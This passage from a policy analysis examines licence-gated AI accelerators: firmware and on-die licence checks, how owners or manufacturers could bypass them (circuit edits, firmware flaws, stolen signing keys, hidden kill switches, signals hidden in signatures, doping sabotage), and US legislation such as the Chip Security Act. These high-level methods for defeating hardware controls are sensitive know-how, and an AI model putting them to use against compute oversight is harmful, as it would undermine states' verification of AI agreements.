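Automation could change the result, since the last column shows a small gain even with 10,000 edits. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports that manufacturers had automated many repetitive tasks over the previous decade, including trench cutting and large sequences of patterns, but that users still wanted much more automation. Machine time would still be a constraint. At $200 an hour, a $2 edit takes 36 seconds, so 10,000 edits would occupy a machine for 100 hours per chip. Freeing 10,000 chips would keep 100 machines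 busy for more than a year.

EAG's experience with hundreds of samples doesn't show whether 10,000 edits on one chip are possible, because making one edit on each of several hundred chips is much easier. A manufacturer could find out by building a test chip with a few hundred security blocks and paying a circuit-edit laboratory to bypass them. The number of failed edits and the hours spent on each block would give a first estimate of the cost per accelerator.

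## What the manufacturer must supply and why rival states must trust it

Only a chip's manufacturer can put a licence check into its die, and nobody has reported an accelerator with checks as thorough as those in Petrie's security blocks. But the accelerators already in data centres contain small processors that run signed firmware. If the manufacturer could use these processors to check licences, an agreement would not have to wait for new chips.

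### A licence check in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version. A licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that contains the chip's device ID, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. The firmware looks for a new licence when the chip starts or has used up its last one. It checks that the device ID is the chip's own, that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It then records the licence number, adds the cycles to an allowance and lets the chip run until the allowance reaches zero. The example licence permits 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

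The chip needs three security features to enforce licences. The first is firmware verification, usually Secure Boot, which stops the owner from installing firmware that lacks the licence check. The second is rollback protection, a permanent counter that stores the oldest firmware version the chip will accept and can only go up. Without it, the owner could reinstall an earlier version that has a genuine signature but no licence check. The third is secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the owner cannot rewrite. It holds the device ID and the record of used licences. If the record were in ordinary flash memory, the owner could restore an old copy and use the same licence again.

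Secure memory may be scarce. Petrie suggests using spare fuses in the chip, but thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and weekly licences would stop working for good in less than two years. With monthly licences the fuses would last eight years, but an owner who left the agreement could have up to a month of work left on every chip. For chips without enough secure memory, he proposes that the chip put random data (a nonce, as in the key check) in each request.

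Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 that the chip has all three features. According to the brief, a device called the CEC authenticates the firmware and prevents rollback before it lets the processor start. He could not tell how much secure memory was free.

In the formal argument, an update of this kind leaves D the same but changes the state s by raising the version counter. An ordinary board still supplies the old firmware, which the die now rejects, and the new version does not run until it receives a licence. The chip is therefore modified, even though nobody has physically altered its silicon.

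This works only if the die itself checks the firmware and stores the counter. Nvidia's product brief describes a complete card and suggests that the CEC is a separate controller on it. If so, an owner who moved the package to a new board would leave the CEC behind. The H100 may repeat the check on the die, but the brief does not make this clear, and the parties to an agreement would have to find out before relying on that check.

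Someone also has to install the update. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. The chip could then send a signed report that its version counter has gone up. Chips that a government had not declared would never get the update.

Firmware also has a weakness that a lock in silicon does not. A chip accepts any signed version at or above its counter, so a mistake in one release can let the owner unlock every chip whose counter has not yet passed that release. While the owner stays in the agreement, the manufacturer can correct the mistake and have the owner raise the counter. An owner who has left the agreement will never install another update, and can search for flaws in the last one for as long as the chips are useful. If finding a flaw cost $10 million, unlocking 100,000 chips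 would cost $100 each, a tenth of the assumed price of a single circuit edit.

Nvidia imposed a similar restriction in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler because the firmware would not have to tell one kind of work from another. Within weeks of the first limited card's launch, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia had signed the driver, so users could remove the limit without breaking the signature.

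### How secure the existing features are

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current or next-generation AI chips are robust enough for an agreement between rival states, and they describe the record of such features as mixed at best. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security component. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for verifying a machine's start-up.

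Part of the problem is how companies design these chips. The experts Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended reserving a region of the chip for security functions, because a small region with one purpose is easier to secure. Nvidia's accelerators use a management processor with broader functions. Hardware companies also rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia said it had no programme for paying people who report flaws. Security measures can slow a chip or delay its release, which gives companies that compete on speed a reason to give security a lower priority.

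In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat confidential computing on recent Intel and AMD processors. Confidential computing is meant to keep a customer's data secret from the machine's operator.

Baker and colleagues allow that existing security features may turn out to be secure enough. They note that people could easily get around Secure Boot on iPhones in the early 2010s, whereas publicly known methods now work only on phones with very old software. However, Apple has had many product generations and a steady supply of attackers to learn from, while an agreement on AI would need its protections to withstand the first serious attempt to break them.

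Firmware licensing is therefore most useful against owners who have few specialists or who want to avoid notice. Petrie argues that physical attacks on it may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A smuggler with 500 accelerators might give up, but a state with 100,000 could fund a search for a single flaw that would unlock all of them.

### Weeks for firmware, years for a die

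If existing chips are not secure enough, the manufacturer has to change the die, which is the slowest part of the machine to change. The table lists the available estimates.

| What changes | Estimated time | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Weeks, by a 2026 estimate; 6 months to write a robust version and 12 to deploy it, by Petrie's | Keep some chips on the old version, or find one flaw that works on all of them |
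| Board | Months for some changes, by the 2026 estimate | Build another board |
| Die | More than two years, by the 2026 estimate; one to four years, by Petrie and Aarne's | Edit the silicon chip by chip, or use older chips |

The two firmware estimates are probably for different jobs. A company can release a small correction in weeks, but outsiders need to review and attack a licence check that must withstand a hostile owner before anyone installs it, since a mistake could be permanent.

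Designing the die is only the first part of the wait, because older chips also have to lose their importance for frontier work. If a manufacturer began at the start of 2027, the transition would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034, based on Petrie and Aarne's total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

Even that assumes that the agreement concerns frontier models, which need more computing power over time. Old chips lose their importance because new models need far more computing power than old chips can supply. Under a treaty with a fixed cap of 10²⁶ operations, older chips would matter for as long as they work, because 100,000 H100s can perform that many operations in 2035 just as they can today.

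Governments could shorten the wait by scrapping old chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They suggest states could begin with methods closer to ready and bring in secure chips later. Petrie's plan likewise starts with firmware and moves to secure chips later. Both would accept licences in the same format, so the regulator could set up its offices and procedures during the first year and keep them when the new chips arrived.

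### What the manufacturer could hide

External modules appeal to rival states because neither has to trust the other's chipmakers. The governments can agree on one open design, oversee its manufacture and take samples apart, as Baker and colleagues suggest. But a binding gate also needs circuitry in the accelerator die, which neither government can design. An American company designs the H100 and a Taiwanese one makes it. China would have to trust both companies, and the United States would have to trust Huawei if the agreement also covered Chinese chips.

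A dishonest manufacturer could build a bypass into the lock for its own country, so that a secret signal let American chips, for example, run without licences while Chinese chips stayed locked. It could also build in a kill switch, so that a secret signal disabled the chips it had exported to the other country.

A government can search for a kill switch by examining its own chips, as many as it is willing to destroy. Searching for a bypass requires examining the rival's chips, so inspectors must be able to choose samples freely from the rival's data centres. A government can also defend itself against a kill switch it has not found, because the chip must receive a signal to trigger it. Isolating a data centre from outside networks removes most of the routes that signal could take.

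The licences would still have to reach the chip, and they could carry the signal. An ECDSA signature, the kind Petrie's blocks check, contains a value that depends on a number the signer picks at random. A signer could try many numbers until part of that value matched a secret pattern, and the licence would still look valid to everyone else. The owner could prevent this by insisting on a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message. That would not stop a hidden counter that disabled the chip after a certain number of hours, because the counter would need no signal.

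With firmware licensing, the manufacturer could bypass the licence check without a hidden circuit. It could sign a new version that lacks the check and give it to its own government, years after inspectors had approved the original. Anyone who stole the signing key could do the same. Petrie also warns that someone might recruit an employee to introduce a backdoor. A rival state would therefore have to trust the company for as long as the chips were in use.

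### A small open design

The usual remedy for distrust is to publish the design. Baker and colleagues call for open, thoroughly examined designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and protection against tampering on the chip, which manufacturers would then build into leading accelerators. A security block suits this approach because it has only 40,000 transistors. Experts from both countries could examine it in detail, and might prove mathematically that it follows its specification.

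But 10,000 copies of that block take up only half a per cent of an H100. A bypass could be anywhere in the other 99.5 per cent, for instance in a test circuit that switches the controlled logic back on. A hidden kill switch would not have to touch the security blocks either. To rule out both, the examiners would need the design of the whole chip, which is among the manufacturer's most valuable secrets. The United States restricts the export of finished Nvidia chips to China, so it is very unlikely to agree to hand over the design.

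The examination could instead take place in a closed room. Baker and colleagues describe such an arrangement for checking workloads. One party supplies and operates the computers, and the other monitors everything that leaves the building, so that only the agreed result gets out. Chinese experts could run their own software on Nvidia's plans and take away only a yes or no. The software's developers would have to make it recognise every dangerous circuit without having seen the design, and they could follow up anything odd only in the same room.

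### Imaging sampled chips

Checking that the factory followed an approved design means taking chips apart, so inspectors can check only a sample. If a government needs at least 10,000 freed accelerators and owns 100,000, at least a tenth of its chips must have the bypass. A random sample of 29 would then have at least a 95 per cent chance of including one of them, and would destroy $870,000 worth of chips. If only 1 per cent of the fleet had the bypass, inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips for the same chance.

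Sampling chips is easier than recognising a bypass in the images, since a bypass of 1,000 transistors is only one in 80 million of an H100's transistors. If every chip has the bypass, a single sample contains it, but more samples won't help if the laboratory cannot see it. Inspectors would be best at catching a factory that made a few chips differently from the rest, because they could compare chips without understanding how they work.

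Some changes to a chip are hard to detect. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed how a factory could sabotage a random-number generator modelled on Intel's by changing only the doping, the impurities that determine how each transistor conducts. The wiring stayed the same and the generator still passed its tests, but its 128-bit output could depend on as few as 32 unpredictable bits. A year later, Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, though this adds to the work of imaging a whole chip.

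In an accelerator, this sabotage would weaken the nonces just as disturbing the oscillators would, but the factory would do it in advance. If 32 bits were unpredictable, a fleet of 100,000 chips could collect licences for three quarters of the possible nonces in about a month, at the rate of use assumed earlier. Nonces based on a count of used licences would avoid this weakness.

### Keys fixed in the mask

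Petrie's off-switch has the public key built into its circuits, so all dies made from one mask share the same key. The manufacturer therefore can't secretly give its own government's chips a different one. Inspectors who read the key from one die know the key in every other die from that mask.

A factory could make a second set of masks for a secret batch. Masks for an advanced process are expensive, but a government could pay for them. Changing the key might require new masks for only one or two layers. Inspectors would have to rely on sampling to find the secret batch.

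A fixed key is also hard to replace. If someone steals the matching private key, every chip with that mask will accept forged licences for as long as it is in use. Designers could include several public keys and a fuse to retire each one, but then whoever controlled the fuses could also retire keys that are still secure.

### Several signatures on each licence

Even if a chip does exactly what its manufacturer claims, the question of who signs its licences remains. Petrie proposes that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, sign each licence. How many must sign matters a great deal. In the table, state A holds one of the signing keys and wants to run its chips against the other states' wishes.

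| Signatures a licence needs | Keys A must steal to license itself | Other parties that must refuse in order to stop A |
|---|---|---|
| One of two states | None | They cannot stop it |
| Both of two states | One | One |
| Two of three parties | One | Two |
| Three of five parties | Two | Three |

With only two states, no required number of signatures works well. If A can sign its own licences, the gate does not bind A. If A needs its rival's signature, the agreement openly gives the rival a kill switch, because it can shut down A's data centres by refusing to sign. With a third signatory, the rival would also have to persuade that party to refuse. Both states would have to accept the third party, though, and each would expect the other to put pressure on it.

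The extra signatures do not have to make the circuit larger. With a threshold signature, each party holds a share of one private key, and together they produce a single signature, which the die checks like any other.

Firmware on existing chips could require signatures from five governments on every licence, but the manufacturer alone could still sign a version that required none. Preventing this would take new chips whose hardware also requires the other parties' signatures on the firmware.

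Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which the inspected state issues its own licences, using a small set of chips whose communications the other side monitors. Each side can see how many chips the other has licensed, but neither can stop the other. This would remove the fear of a shutdown and might make the scheme much easier to negotiate. But if the state withdrew, it could keep issuing licences unmonitored, so the arrangement helps verify an agreement but does not gate the chips.

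### The H20 and Nvidia's answer

Governments already argue about hidden switches in chips that no one has shown to contain them. The H20 is a weaker accelerator that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the US government had agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and to submit documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips but published no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

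In 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, was planning a bill to track exported chips and prevent chips without a proper export licence from starting up. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed.

On 5 August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips do not have backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a hardware kill switch would be a permanent flaw that customers could not control and that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious weaknesses. He did not object to optional software for monitoring or shutting down equipment, as long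 as the customer controlled it.

Reber's objection applies even to a published licence check, which would not be a secret backdoor. He rejects any control that the owner cannot switch off, and a gate is binding only if the owner cannot switch it off. Requiring signatures from several parties and making any refusal temporary would limit the damage from misuse, but one flaw or one set of stolen keys could still stop a very large number of chips.

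Petrie suggests that manufacturers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. But those customers would have to want a chip that a foreign regulator could stop, and Beijing objected to the H20 on the mere suspicion that it had such a function.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, would require location tracking, which is much less than a gate. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Foster is among the sponsors of the House version. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one tracking method, in which a server at a known place times the chip's reply. This method reports on the chip's location but does not stop the chip from running.

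The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected that location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. But according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft did not require kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left stronger measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, to a later study.

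The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes it as light regulation that requires neither location tracking nor remote shutdown. Companies would have to strengthen their checks against smuggling and report to the Commerce Department, and some existing security practices could count towards the requirement.

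In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that senators were about to add the Act to the annual defence bill. By November it was in the Senate's version, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support grew that month amid reports about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both backed chip restrictions in the final bill, and that lawmakers were circulating revised texts.

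The final wording was still open in early December. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, describes an Act, stricter than the House committee's version, that would make chipmakers track their processors. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) confirms that Congress was still considering the measure on 4 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65 per cent.

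On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. Nothing in the announcement would stop a chip from running.

Foster now wants to return to the stronger half of his first plan. Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that he intends to introduce a bill in early 2027 under which a chip would need a valid licence to run. That would be a default-off chip, and how hard it would be for the owner to bypass the licence check would depend on whether the check was in firmware or in new silicon. For export control, the US government could sign the licences alone. In an agreement between rivals,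 that would let the US shut down China's accelerators while US accelerators remained under no outside control.
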